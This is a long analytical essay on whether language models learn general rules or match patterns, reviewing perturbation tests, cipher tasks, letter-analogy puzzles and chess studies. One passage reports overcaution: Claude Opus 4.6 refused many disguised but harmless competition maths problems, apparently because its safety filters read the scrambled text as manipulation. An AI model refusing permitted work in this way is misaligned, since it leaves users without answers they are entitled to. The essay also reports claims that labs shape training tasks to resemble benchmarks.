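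Training on abstract puzzles can help with ordinary questions, but in this study it did so unreliably. All four of the Qwen model's gains came from a method that adds new components to the network and leaves the old parameters unchanged, which suggests that some of the losses came from damage to existing skills. The study also used only one puzzle type for each kind of reasoning, so an advantage for "deduction" may be an advantage for that particular puzzle. The team compared the trained models with untrained ones but had no group trained on equally long solutions without logic, so some of the gain could come from a habit of working more carefully through each step.

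### When something else causes the failure

People who hold this view say that many famous failures come from tokenisation, poor image perception, limits on output or the harness. Researchers can test what each explanation predicts.

If tokenisation causes a model to miscount the letters in "strawberry", its errors should depend on how the tokeniser splits each word, and should mostly disappear when every letter is its own token. If the model still miscounts a list of separate letters, the problem is counting. For a visual puzzle, a researcher can ask the model to describe the picture, then give it a correct description in text. If the model's description is wrong but it solves the puzzle from the correct one, the problem is perception. If an output limit causes the failure, the answer should be correct up to the point where it stops, and the model should be able to finish with a higher limit.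 To test whether the harness is the cause, a researcher can run the same model with different software that contains no hints about the task.

Lake and Baroni ran a check of this sort on SCAN. Their networks did badly on commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training, possibly because they stopped too early. To test this, the researchers forced each answer to have the correct length. The best network's score rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent, so stopping early explained a large part of the failure, though its share may be smaller than the rise implies because supplying the length also gave away part of the answer. Even with this help, accuracy fell from about 96 per cent on sequences of 24 actions to 23 per cent on sequences of 48.

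Badly written questions can also make low scores misleading. Cao and colleagues took their logic puzzles from an earlier dataset and found that models misread the instructions for abduction, which did not make clear that a "known" statement could be false. They rewrote the instructions before training any models. A low score with the original wording would have been poor evidence that models are bad at abduction.

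### What should happen if models learn rules

If a model has learned general rules, changing the names in a familiar problem should barely affect its accuracy. Changing the numbers should lower accuracy only to the extent that the new numbers make the problem harder, as longer sums do because they have more columns to get wrong. A large drop after changing only the names would count against the view, unless someone could trace it to a cause such as tokenisation.

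Models should also succeed on new tasks that combine procedures they have practised. Here the two views are harder to separate, because both predict success after practice on similar tasks. They disagree about new tasks with a different structure. A developer could test this by training a model on some families of games and leaving others out, but outsiders rarely know enough about a model's training to run such a test.

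If models learn general rules, errors should disappear from later versions in groups instead of one by one. A model that has learned to carry digits correctly should improve on sums of every length, including sums that no critic has published. Errors with another cause, such as a tokeniser that successive versions share, would be exceptions.

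## The view that models generalise, but less well than people

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, argued in 2023 that predicting text well requires understanding the reality behind it. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he called the most fundamental thing about them. The two opinions are compatible, because a model may learn real rules and still need far more examples than a person would, or fail to apply the rules where a person would apply them without thinking.

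Sutskever was trying to explain why models do well on hard tests while their economic impact lags far behind, and why a model that does remarkable work can also alternate between two bugs in a program, bringing one back each time it fixes the other. The economic lag is weak evidence on its own that models generalise less well than people, because companies can be slow to adopt a tool that works, but slow adoption doesn't explain the bugs.

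One of Sutskever's explanations, which he called whimsical, is that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused. The other is about how developers choose training tasks. They have little to choose in pretraining, because they want all the text they can get, but somebody has to invent the tasks for reinforcement learning. Sutskever has heard that every company has a team doing this. He thinks these teams take inspiration from published tests, probably without meaning to, because they want a new model to score well when it is released. If the model also generalises poorly, it will be excellent at the tests and noticeably worse at ordinary work.

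This can happen without any test questions leaking. Sutskever was passing on hearsay and named no company, but Andrej Karpathy, another early OpenAI researcher, made the same complaint a month later. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, he described laboratories building training tasks that closely resembled the benchmarks, and wrote that "Training on the test set is a new art form". Both men are well placed, but their agreement is not a measurement. If they are right, new models should score higher on well-known tests than on equally hard tests of the same kind written after the models' training ended.

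### The two students

Sutskever's best-known argument compares models to two students. The first wants to be the best competitive programmer, practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises every technique. The second practises for 100 hours and also does very well. When Sutskever asked which would have the better career, Patel chose the second. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and generate more by varying them.

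The analogy is a good warning about scores because, as Chollet argued, enough practice can produce skill in a poor learner. But it doesn't show that the drilled student learned nothing general in those 10,000 hours.

The student analogy also leaves out pretraining. Patel asked what the talented student had been doing before the 100 hours, and Sutskever answered only that some people have "it". Patel then suggested thinking of pretraining as 10,000 hours of practice at everything at once. A learner with that much practice could be bad at transferring skills between fields but would rarely need to do so until it met something its training had not covered.

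Patel thought developers could respond either by adding more kinds of practice or by looking for a method by which practice at one thing improves performance at others. Sutskever is pursuing a new method. He expects current techniques to keep improving for a while and then "peter out", and he guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He told Patel that he has ideas about how to build one but couldn't discuss them in detail. His company had still published no research by August 2026, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. So his public case consists of observations and analogies, from someone who has raised billions of dollars to try a different approach. It could still be right, but outsiders cannot check his ideas for the new method, which would be the most informative part.

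### Jagged intelligence

Karpathy uses the term "jagged intelligence" for great ability alongside basic blunders. Garson O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces Karpathy's use of the term to 2024 and suggests that he took the idea from a 2023 paper co-written by Ethan Mollick, which described a "jagged technological frontier" with tasks of seemingly similar difficulty on either side. The usual contrast is between mathematics and common sense. The Irish Times' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (2026) compares AI's weak common sense with its results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems.

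Karpathy attributes the unevenness to what training rewards. In Patel's *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from October 2025, he pointed out that a zebra runs within minutes of birth, so evolution must have built in the ability. Language models begin by imitating documents from the internet, so he calls them "ghosts" rather than animals. Reinforcement learning then improves them most at and around tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. He also suspects that models rely too much on what they remember. Agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks, struggle when a task is unlike anything on the internet, and he thinks they might do better with less knowledge. He would like to remove most of it and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods.

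Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in her June 2026 essay for The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar ones, while a model can fail on a problem very like one it has just solved. She thinks this is because people actively look for information, act on the world through their bodies and care what happens when they learn, whereas a language model learns by predicting the next word.

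These differences are real, but they don't explain the pattern of successes and failures. Lacking a body can't explain why a model solves an olympiad problem but gets a primary-school problem wrong, since it has no body in either case. Karpathy's account explains the pattern better because it predicts where models will be strong. Mitchell also writes that the strange failures "have not gone away as these systems have progressed". Her main example is a study by researchers at Apple in which models did much worse on school arithmetic when an irrelevant remark was added, such as that five of the kiwis were rather small. She dates those results to 2025, so they don't show how the models of June 2026 behave.

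Unevenness alone does not show that a system generalises badly. A pocket calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers but can't answer "what is two plus two?" in words, and this isn't puzzling because we don't expect its abilities to follow the same pattern as ours. Karpathy accepts in his year in review that human intelligence is also jagged, in a different way. The kiwi problem is better evidence of poor generalisation than a contrast between mathematics and common sense, because the remark about size does not change the required sum. A system that has the rule and can tell which facts matter should solve the problem with or without the remark.

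None of the three seems to have changed position during 2026. In April Karpathy spoke at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia. He posted a write-up with "jagged intelligence" in the title, and MarketNews reproduced it as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026). He was still asking how one model could reorganise a 100,000-line program and also advise someone to walk to the car wash to get their car washed. Mitchell's essay is from June, though she explained in her newsletter, in *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"*, that the journal chose the title and that she had proposed "The Nature of AI's Intelligence".

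When Nvidia invested in Sutskever's company in July, he said it was working on overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions, according to *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* in the Russian news site The Insider. This fits what he told Patel. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported speculation that the company had a model whose parameters change while it reads, so that it keeps what it learns. Sutskever did not comment.

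### What counts as an example

Models seem to need more examples than people. Llama 3, a model from Meta, trained on 15 trillion tokens. A child who hears or reads 50,000 words a day, a generous estimate, will have heard or read about 270 million words by the age of fifteen. At four tokens to every three words, Llama 3 trained on roughly 40,000 times as much text. Sutskever says that a fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and would not make the mistakes that models make.

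But the child also sees, and if what the child sees counts as data, people get more data than models do. Fifteen years contain about 315 million waking seconds, so the child would need about 48,000 tokens a second to match Llama 3. If each number encoding a picture counts as one token, sixteen small colour photographs a second would supply that many, and human eyesight takes in far more than that.

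This count probably makes models look better than they should. What we see changes little from one moment to the next, and variety seems to matter more than volume when a network learns a rule. Sutskever recalls that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house and had seen little variety. People born blind learn language and mathematics without any of this visual data.

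Sutskever mentions an argument he attributes to Yann LeCun, that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but says evolution may explain part of this. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so teenagers start with abilities that suit driving well. He does not think this explanation works for mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. If people learn even these quickly and reliably, he reasons, they probably have a better general method of learning than models.

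That is his strongest argument, but it has a gap. Mathematics and programming are new, but some abilities they draw on (following a sequence of steps, keeping track of objects, planning) may be much older. People also learn both subjects from teachers and textbooks that others have spent centuries adapting to human learners. Sutskever accepts that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case part of the human advantage would come from better hardware.

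Patel pointed out that evolution can pass on only what fits into a person's DNA, which he put at three gigabytes. The figure is actually about 750 megabytes, because the human genome has about 3 billion letters from an alphabet of four, and each letter takes two bits. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model with 8 billion parameters can store nearly five times as much. Patel concluded that evolution gives us a way of finding knowledge more than it gives us knowledge. A genome this small can still be very valuable, and countless animals lived and died as it evolved. But anyone who counts those lives on the human side of the comparison should also count, on the models' side, the years of experiments that led researchers to the transformer.

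Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for a process that nobody can rerun. If that is right, the examples in a model's prompt, rather than its pretraining data, correspond to the examples in a person's lesson, and models look far more efficient. For instance, Lake and Baroni's small transformer learned an invented language from a few phrases about as well as people did, though only after long training on other invented languages.

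Pretraining is an imperfect stand-in, though. As Karpathy himself says, it supplies a huge amount of knowledge as well as the ability to learn, so a model has already read about the subject before its lesson starts. A standard model also loses what it learned from a prompt when the conversation ends, whereas the teenager can still drive the following week.

Sutskever is very likely right that people need much less practice than models to learn something like programming from scratch. It is much less clear whether a trained model needs more examples than a person to learn its next task. A fairer test would teach people and models the same invented game, with the same explanation and number of practice rounds, and then change the game in ways the lesson did not cover.

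### Where the three views part

The table lists what each view predicts about the main disputed questions. Some entries are inferences, especially those on internal mechanisms, because people who hold these views rarely say what they expect to find inside a network.

| Question | Models match patterns | Models learn general rules | Models generalise, but less well than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered problems | Accuracy falls when only the surface changes. Practice on one variant does not help with the next. | New names make almost no difference. New numbers matter only if they make the problem harder. | Accuracy falls by less than it would with pure matching, but by more than it does for people. |
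| New tasks | Models succeed only after extensive practice on similar tasks, or with the missing structure supplied in software. | Models succeed by combining procedures they have learned, even when the task as a whole is unfamiliar. | Models succeed on some, but need more examples than people and do best near tasks they trained on. |
| Internal mechanisms | Mostly separate pathways for particular kinds of input. | One mechanism that handles many inputs with different surfaces. | Shared mechanisms that work over a limited range, mixed with memorised shortcuts. |
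| New mathematics | Proofs depend on human guidance and automatic checking, and the success does not spread to fields without a checker. | Models find new arguments with less and less guidance, and the same skill helps in other fields. | Results are excellent where practice and checking are plentiful, with blunders on easier problems elsewhere. |
| Persistence of errors | Published errors disappear one by one, while new variants of them still cause failures. | Whole families of errors disappear together, except those with a separate cause such as the tokeniser. | Errors disappear fastest where developers train and test. Odd failures continue elsewhere. |
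| Levelling off | Errors on unfamiliar tasks stop falling, even as scores on familiar ones rise. | Errors keep falling as training becomes more varied, until faults in the tests set the limit. | Current methods bring further gains and then slow down, until someone finds a better way to learn. |

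## What happens when familiar problems are reworded or altered

Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. If Alice had four brothers and two sisters, her brother would have three. The answer is always one more than the number of Alice's sisters, however many brothers she has.

In a perturbation test, a model answers several versions of a question like this. Someone who has worked out the rule should do equally well on all of them, and someone who knows the rule but sometimes forgets to count Alice should do a little worse, by about the same amount on each. If a model nearly always solves one version and nearly always fails another, the particular numbers must be affecting how it arrives at an answer.

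### The swings on the Alice problem

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, found swings of this kind. They wrote four versions of the problem, with no number above seven, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times. GPT-4 averaged 48 per cent, but it solved one version almost every time and another almost never. GPT-4o averaged 59 per cent and Claude 3 Opus 51, while most other models stayed below 40 and several never got the answer right. On the versions that models usually failed, the most common answer was wrong, so taking a majority vote over many attempts would not have helped.

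The team then kept the first sentence and changed only the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the original problem. Models that had nearly always failed the original did well on all three, and the swings mostly disappeared. So the models could read the numbers, follow the family relations and add one, but they could not reliably combine these steps to count a brother's sisters.

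Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the team published the problem, and solved nearly every version. But it did much worse on a new variant that mentioned Alice and a brother called Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original problem had leaked into its training data. To show what a leak would do, they trained a small Llama model on examples of the original. Its score rose from almost zero to almost 100 per cent on the original but stayed low on the new variant. This is what the pattern-matching view predicts, at least for a small model. The result is weaker evidence about Claude, because a month is very little time for a published problem to get into a finished model.

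Reasoning models did better, but their scores still fluctuated. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59 per cent on a variant about friends instead of siblings, although it scored 97 per cent on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 94 per cent on MATH-500 and 0.3 per cent on the friends problem. The scores of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini fluctuated only slightly and averaged above 70 per cent across the friends problem and two harder variants. Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that these two models had been trained on similar problems. They also acknowledge that their set of variants is not very diverse, so the study shows that such failures occur but not how common they are.

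### School arithmetic with new names and numbers

Researchers at Apple released a much broader test, GSM-Symbolic, in 2024, in the same study that contains the kiwi problem Melanie Mitchell cites. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new questions. Across 25 models, accuracy was consistently lower on the new questions than on the originals. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that, in a separate test, adding one clause to a problem cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent. The Apple team concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

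Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) argued in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* that much of the first result could be chance. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right could easily get 76 or 84 on another hundred of the same difficulty, so scoring a few points lower than on the original 100 means little. They retested 20 of the models using a method that allows for some questions being harder than others, and only 8 showed a statistically significant change.

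The new questions also contained larger numbers, although the Apple paper had said that the range did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the logarithms of the whole numbers in each question:

number load = log₁₀(first number) + log₁₀(second number) + …

A question containing 5, 20 and 300 has a load of 0.7 + 1.3 + 2.5 = 4.5, and each extra digit adds about 1. When this load was taken into account, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

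The causes also seemed to vary between models. One small model, phi-2, stopped doing worse on the new questions when it could write a program to do the arithmetic. Another, Gemma 2B, stopped when the worked examples in its prompt listed all the quantities before solving the problem, which suggests that it had been losing track of which number belonged to what. For two others, the only explanation the team found was that the models were repeating patterns from their training.

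This is a good reason to distrust general conclusions drawn from small average drops. But a drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, and 100 base questions are too few to detect a small one. Długosz and colleagues also left out the test with irrelevant clauses, where the fall of 65 per cent is far too large to be chance.

### How newer models do

More recent models seem largely able to ignore irrelevant clauses in a problem. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* used the same 100 problems in August 2026 and found that only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, did far worse when irrelevant context was added. The stronger models also coped with most changes of wording and format. Mitchell wrote two months earlier that strange failures "have not gone away", but her main example was errors caused by irrelevant clauses,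 which newer models mostly no longer make.

School arithmetic may have become too easy to expose a weakness. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) used harder problems from AIME, a competition for strong American secondary-school students, and disguised the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. One version reversed the order of the words, another alternated the letters of two problems, and a third ran the text down one column of a grid and up the next. The prompt explained how to recover the original in every version except one, where the change was very simple.

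GPT-5.4 lost 3 per cent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8. The models with publicly available parameters did far worse, with one small Nemotron model losing 53 per cent and a Qwen model 47. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent, but mainly because it refused to answer, which doesn't show whether it could have solved the problems. The team guesses that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to manipulate it.

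Golikov and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is often "overfit to standard textual presentation". But in most of these tests, a model has to unscramble the text before it can start on the mathematics. The Qwen model scored zero when the letters of two problems alternated, which breaks up the tokens it normally receives. All the models did fairly well when the changes affected only words, as when "prime" became "not not prime". The large drops in score therefore probably have more to do with handling individual characters than with mathematics. Giving the models the correctly unscrambled text after a failure would help settle this.

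Leading models can still fail on altered problems that haven't been scrambled. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that performance on olympiad-style problems dropped after changes such as new variable names, irrelevant information, or edits by experts who knew which assumptions the problem left unstated. It presents these drops as examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often a typical change would cause a failure.

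### Training models to write programs

Practice at writing down the general method might help a model that fails because it has not learned that method. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* by having models answer with short Python programs. If two problems differ only in their numbers, the same program should solve both with the numbers changed. The computer does the arithmetic, so a wrong answer usually means the model chose the wrong method.

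One study tested models on 1,121 GSM8K questions and 6,701 versions with changed numbers. Even fairly recent models did much worse on the changed versions. When reasoning in words, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell from 97 to 73 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp from 97 to 74.

The team then trained two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on programs that solve school problems. In one form of the training, they replaced the names and numbers with labelled variables, so that the model saw only the structure of the solution. After this training, the Llama model was much more consistent, and the number of questions it got right in the original but wrong in at least one altered version fell from 431 to 212. Yet the gap between its average scores on original and altered questions narrowed only from 14.4 to 13.7 points.

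Both can be true because the average score depends on how many altered versions a model fails, while consistency depends on how many questions those versions come from. Six failures lower the average score by the same amount whether they come from six different questions or all from one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to "fail the same way". The improvement in consistency mostly disappeared when the models reasoned in words, and it did not carry over to harder competition problems.

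Some of the remaining gap comes from failing to round. Suppose a school needs buses for 120 pupils and each bus holds 40. Dividing gives the right answer, 3. If the question is changed to 130 pupils, dividing gives 3.25, but the school needs 4 buses, so a program that only divides is now wrong. When the team rounded answers automatically, the trained Llama model's score on altered questions rose from 74.6 to 83.1 per cent, compared with 88.2 on the originals. If rounding would not have changed the original score, failing to round accounts for more than half of the gap.

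Failing to round up is a failure to learn the method, but a much narrower one than being unable to abstract. About 8 per cent of the altered GSM8K questions also had wrong answers in the key. Zhou and colleagues say that removing these questions made only a modest difference, but only about 5 points were left to explain after accounting for the rounding errors.

Studies differ on whether writing programs is safer than reasoning in words. Zhou and colleagues found that untrained models usually lost less accuracy with programs than with words, but *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found programs the least robust method on GSM-Symbolic. The paper suggests that a model reasoning in words may notice a mistake and recover, while a computer runs a mistaken program exactly as written.

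### New questions and private tests

Altered questions still resemble the public ones they came from, so another way to check for contamination is to write entirely new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new problems modelled on GSM8K. Some families of models scored noticeably lower on the new set, which suggests that contamination had raised their GSM8K scores. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets, so contamination did not explain their high scores.

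Models can be trained on test questions once they are published, so some testers now keep their questions private. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models by their combined score on several tests, gave private questions more weight in September "to prevent gaming". The new version of its index, released on 28 October, went further, placing 60 per cent of the weight on private tests or hidden answers, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The best model with open or soon-to-be-open parameters trailed the leader by 3 points in the previous version and by 12 in the new one.

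The Chinese outlet took this as a sign that practice on public questions had inflated some scores. That may be part of the explanation, but Artificial Analysis also changed what it tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that nearly a third of the new index comes from office projects with thousands of source files and from changes to real software. A model could fall behind on these because they are harder, even if it had never seen an old test question. GSM1k is better evidence because its questions were meant to differ from GSM8K's only in being new.

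### Letter puzzles in unfamiliar alphabets

None of this shows how much worse people do when a problem changes. The best evidence on that comes from a long-running dispute about puzzles based on changes such as "abcd" to "abce". In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved such puzzles better than college students. Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis later gave the puzzles to people and GPT models. The models did worse with reordered alphabets. They also had great difficulty when symbols replaced the letters, while people did not.

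Webb's group replied that the reordered puzzles also required counting along an unfamiliar list, a separate weakness of language models. They found that a model could solve the puzzles when it could write and run code. This is a fair test of that explanation, because the code can do the counting but the model still has to work out what changed.

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues added children to the comparison in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (April 2026). They gave the same five kinds of puzzle to 62 adults, about 40 children aged seven to nine, and four models from 2024. The puzzles used the Latin alphabet first, then the Greek alphabet, then an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols. In Greek, for example, αβ becomes αγ, so ζη should become ζθ. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

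| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

All four models did about as well as the children or better with the familiar alphabet, but worse than the children with symbols.

Stevenson and colleagues also tested whether the models could name the letters just before and after a given one. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three alphabets, so not knowing the order cannot explain why it got worse at the puzzles. On both this test and the puzzles, Llama did well with the Latin and Greek alphabets but badly with the symbols. This fits the explanation from Webb's group, which may therefore be right for some models but not others.

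A more serious problem is that the models could write only ten tokens per answer, too few to work through a puzzle step by step. The study also included no reasoning models. Its results are good evidence that the models of 2024 could not transfer the rule immediately, as people seemed to, but they do not show that the models could not transfer it at all.

### How much worse people do

In that study, people did no worse when the alphabet changed. But they saw the alphabets in a fixed order, with the same rules each time, so practice may have hidden a small drop. The models could also see their earlier questions and answers, but their scores still fell.

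People may not do equally well on every altered word problem. They have more chances to make mistakes with larger numbers, and an irrelevant remark could easily distract someone who is tired or in a hurry. Nezhurina and colleagues say that adults can easily solve the Alice problem, and Golikov and colleagues call their disguises trivial for a person with pen and paper, but neither paper compares human scores with the models' scores. Zhou and colleagues did not test people on their altered arithmetic either.

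The swings from almost 100 per cent to almost zero on the Alice problem are so large that human scores would be unlikely to change the conclusion. But human scores could matter for a loss of 3 per cent, like GPT-5.4's on the disguised competition problems, because people might well lose more than that if they had to read a problem up and down the columns of a grid before solving it.

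## Tasks that are rare in the training data

Language models have seen thousands of school arithmetic problems, so changing the names in one doesn't make the task unfamiliar. Researchers can also test models on a task that is rare in the training data but about as easy as a common one. A model that has learned the general procedure should do about equally well on both.

### A common cipher and a rare one

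Shift ciphers suit this test well. To encode a message, you move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, starting again at *a* after *z*. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu", and with a shift of 13 it becomes "png". Anyone who can undo one shift can undo all 25, but some shifts are much more common online than others. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. Shifts of 1 and 3 appear in tutorials, according to *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), and Julius Caesar is said to have used a shift of 3.

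In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They told it the size of the shift and showed it an example. GPT-4 got 82 per cent right with a shift of 1, 76 per cent with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. The other 22 shifts are uncommon, and it got less than 3 per cent right with each of them, including 2 per cent with a shift of 2. Difficulty can't explain this, because a shift of 2 takes less counting than a shift of 3.

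Other pairs of tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 joined the first letters of a list of words correctly 76 per cent of the time, but the second letters only 3 per cent of the time. It sorted words into alphabetical order with 80 per cent accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32 per cent. It sorted numbers equally well in ascending and descending order, which web text mentions with similar frequency. This suggests that the gap for words isn't just because reverse order is harder.

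McCoy and colleagues had predicted these results from the way models learn. A network that learns to predict internet text gets more practice at common tasks. It also learns which sentences are likely, and this can interfere with a task that has only one right answer. By Bayes' rule, the best guess at the hidden sentence is the one that maximises

probability of the coded text given the sentence × probability of the sentence

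Only one sentence fits a text in cipher, so how common that sentence is in English should make no difference. But a network that decodes imperfectly will give several sentences some chance. If the coded text seems to fit the right sentence ten times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times more common in English, the network will favour the wrong one. GPT-4 decoded a message with a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". Even with the familiar shift of 13, its accuracy fell from 51 per cent on ordinary sentences to 13 per cent on jumbled ones.

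The team claimed that rare tasks are harder for language models, not that they are impossible. In most of its tests, the models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. People would also struggle to decode a whole sentence in their heads, but they would hardly find a shift of 2 harder than a shift of 3.

A year later the same researchers repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model scored about the same on the common and rare versions of all five tasks tested. The difference returned when they made two of the tasks harder. The model was worse at sorting words into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order when every word began with *i*, and worse at ciphers with a shift of 12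 than with a shift of 13 when the hidden sentence was unlikely. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 92 per cent for the likeliest sentences to 47 per cent for the least likely. It was almost perfect on second-letter acronyms, but used far more tokens on them than on first-letter ones.

o1-preview could apply the general procedure to rare shifts, but GPT-4 could not when it had to answer immediately. o1-preview still made errors that favoured likely sentences. Both models are old, but the two problems are worth distinguishing in newer ones, because a model that lacks the procedure needs a different fix from one that applies it with a bias towards likely sentences.

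### Chess positions that nobody has played

Chess makes it possible to estimate how familiar a problem is without seeing a model's training data. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, put together 1,500 positions in three equal groups:

- Familiar positions were openings that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of over 2.7 million games by strong players.
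- Intermediate positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, and none of them was in the database.
- Unfamiliar positions had the kings and up to ten other pieces a side scattered over the board at random.

The models received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, then valued the position before and after the move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn:

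loss = value before the move − value after it, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1,000

A move with a loss below 10 is about as good as the program's own choice, and one with a loss far above 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000.

Each answer included the move in two notations. The table uses the notation that names the start and end squares, and shows the average loss and the percentage of illegal moves.

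| Model | Loss, familiar | Loss, intermediate | Loss, unfamiliar | Illegal, familiar | Illegal, intermediate | Illegal, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 | 893 | 989 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 175 | 514 | 849 | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 | 441 | 838 | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 | 70 | 287 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |

Every model did worse as positions became less familiar. When the GPT models did little reasoning, even their legal moves in unfamiliar positions were no better than random ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, tested at their lowest reasoning settings, showed the same pattern. In the main analysis, which used the other notation, Gemini's share of illegal moves rose from 0.2 per cent in familiar positions to 52 per cent in unfamiliar ones, and Claude's rose from 2 to 72 per cent. Part of Claude's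 failure was unrelated to chess, because in 200 of the 500 unfamiliar positions it began reasoning in prose, against instructions, and reached its output limit. Excluding these answers lowers its share of illegal moves to 54 per cent.

Pleiss and colleagues conclude that progress is slowing, especially in unfamiliar positions, where GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was barely better than GPT-4o. But minimal reasoning turns off most of what was new in GPT-5. With moderate reasoning, its loss in unfamiliar positions was a third of GPT-4o's. The comparison therefore shows a slowdown for models that have to answer almost at once, but not for successive generations in general.

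### Whether reasoning widened the gap

The study also reports that reasoning widened GPT-5's generalisation gap, measured as the loss in unfamiliar positions divided by the loss in familiar ones. By the table's figures, this ratio rose from 15 to 31 when GPT-5 reasoned more. In the main analysis, it rose from about 16 to about 25.

The absolute gap shrank. The difference between the two losses was 782 centipawns with minimal reasoning and 278 with moderate reasoning.

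Both calculations are correct. The ratio rose because the loss in familiar positions was already small and became tiny. A model that lost 1 centipawn in familiar positions and 40 in unfamiliar ones would have a ratio of 40, though it would be playing well in both. The ceiling also matters, because an illegal move can't count for more than 1,000. If we leave out illegal moves, the ratio hardly changes (20.4 before and 20.0 after), although the two figures then cover different sets of positions.

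Pleiss and colleagues prefer relative measures because there was far more loss to remove in unfamiliar positions. That is reasonable for comparing the proportion of the loss that reasoning removed, which was 83 per cent in familiar positions and 66 per cent in unfamiliar ones. But the absolute gap is more useful for judging how much worse GPT-5 plays when it can't rely on positions it has seen, and reasoning cut that gap by almost two thirds.

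The paper's conclusion that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation is hard to accept. GPT-5 can't have memorised positions that a program had just generated at random, yet reasoning cut its illegal moves in them from 65 per cent to 12 per cent. It did need about five times as many tokens per move as in familiar openings.

The illegal moves are still the study's best evidence against the models, because the rules of chess are the same in every position, even if a good move may be harder to find in a strange one. The team did not test people on these positions, but it cites an experiment in which both experts and novices made errors less than 1 per cent of the time when detecting checks in an unfamiliar notation. That is a simpler task than choosing a move.

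Checks complicate this comparison, because the player to move was in check in 54 per cent of the random positions and 0.4 per cent of the familiar ones. A player in check may only make a move that ends it. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 22 per cent of the random positions where it was in check and in about 1 per cent of the others. It evidently could apply the rules for moving each piece but often failed to detect or deal with a check. The older models did worse in random positions even when they were not in check, so their failure was not limited to handling checks.

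### Programs in obscure languages

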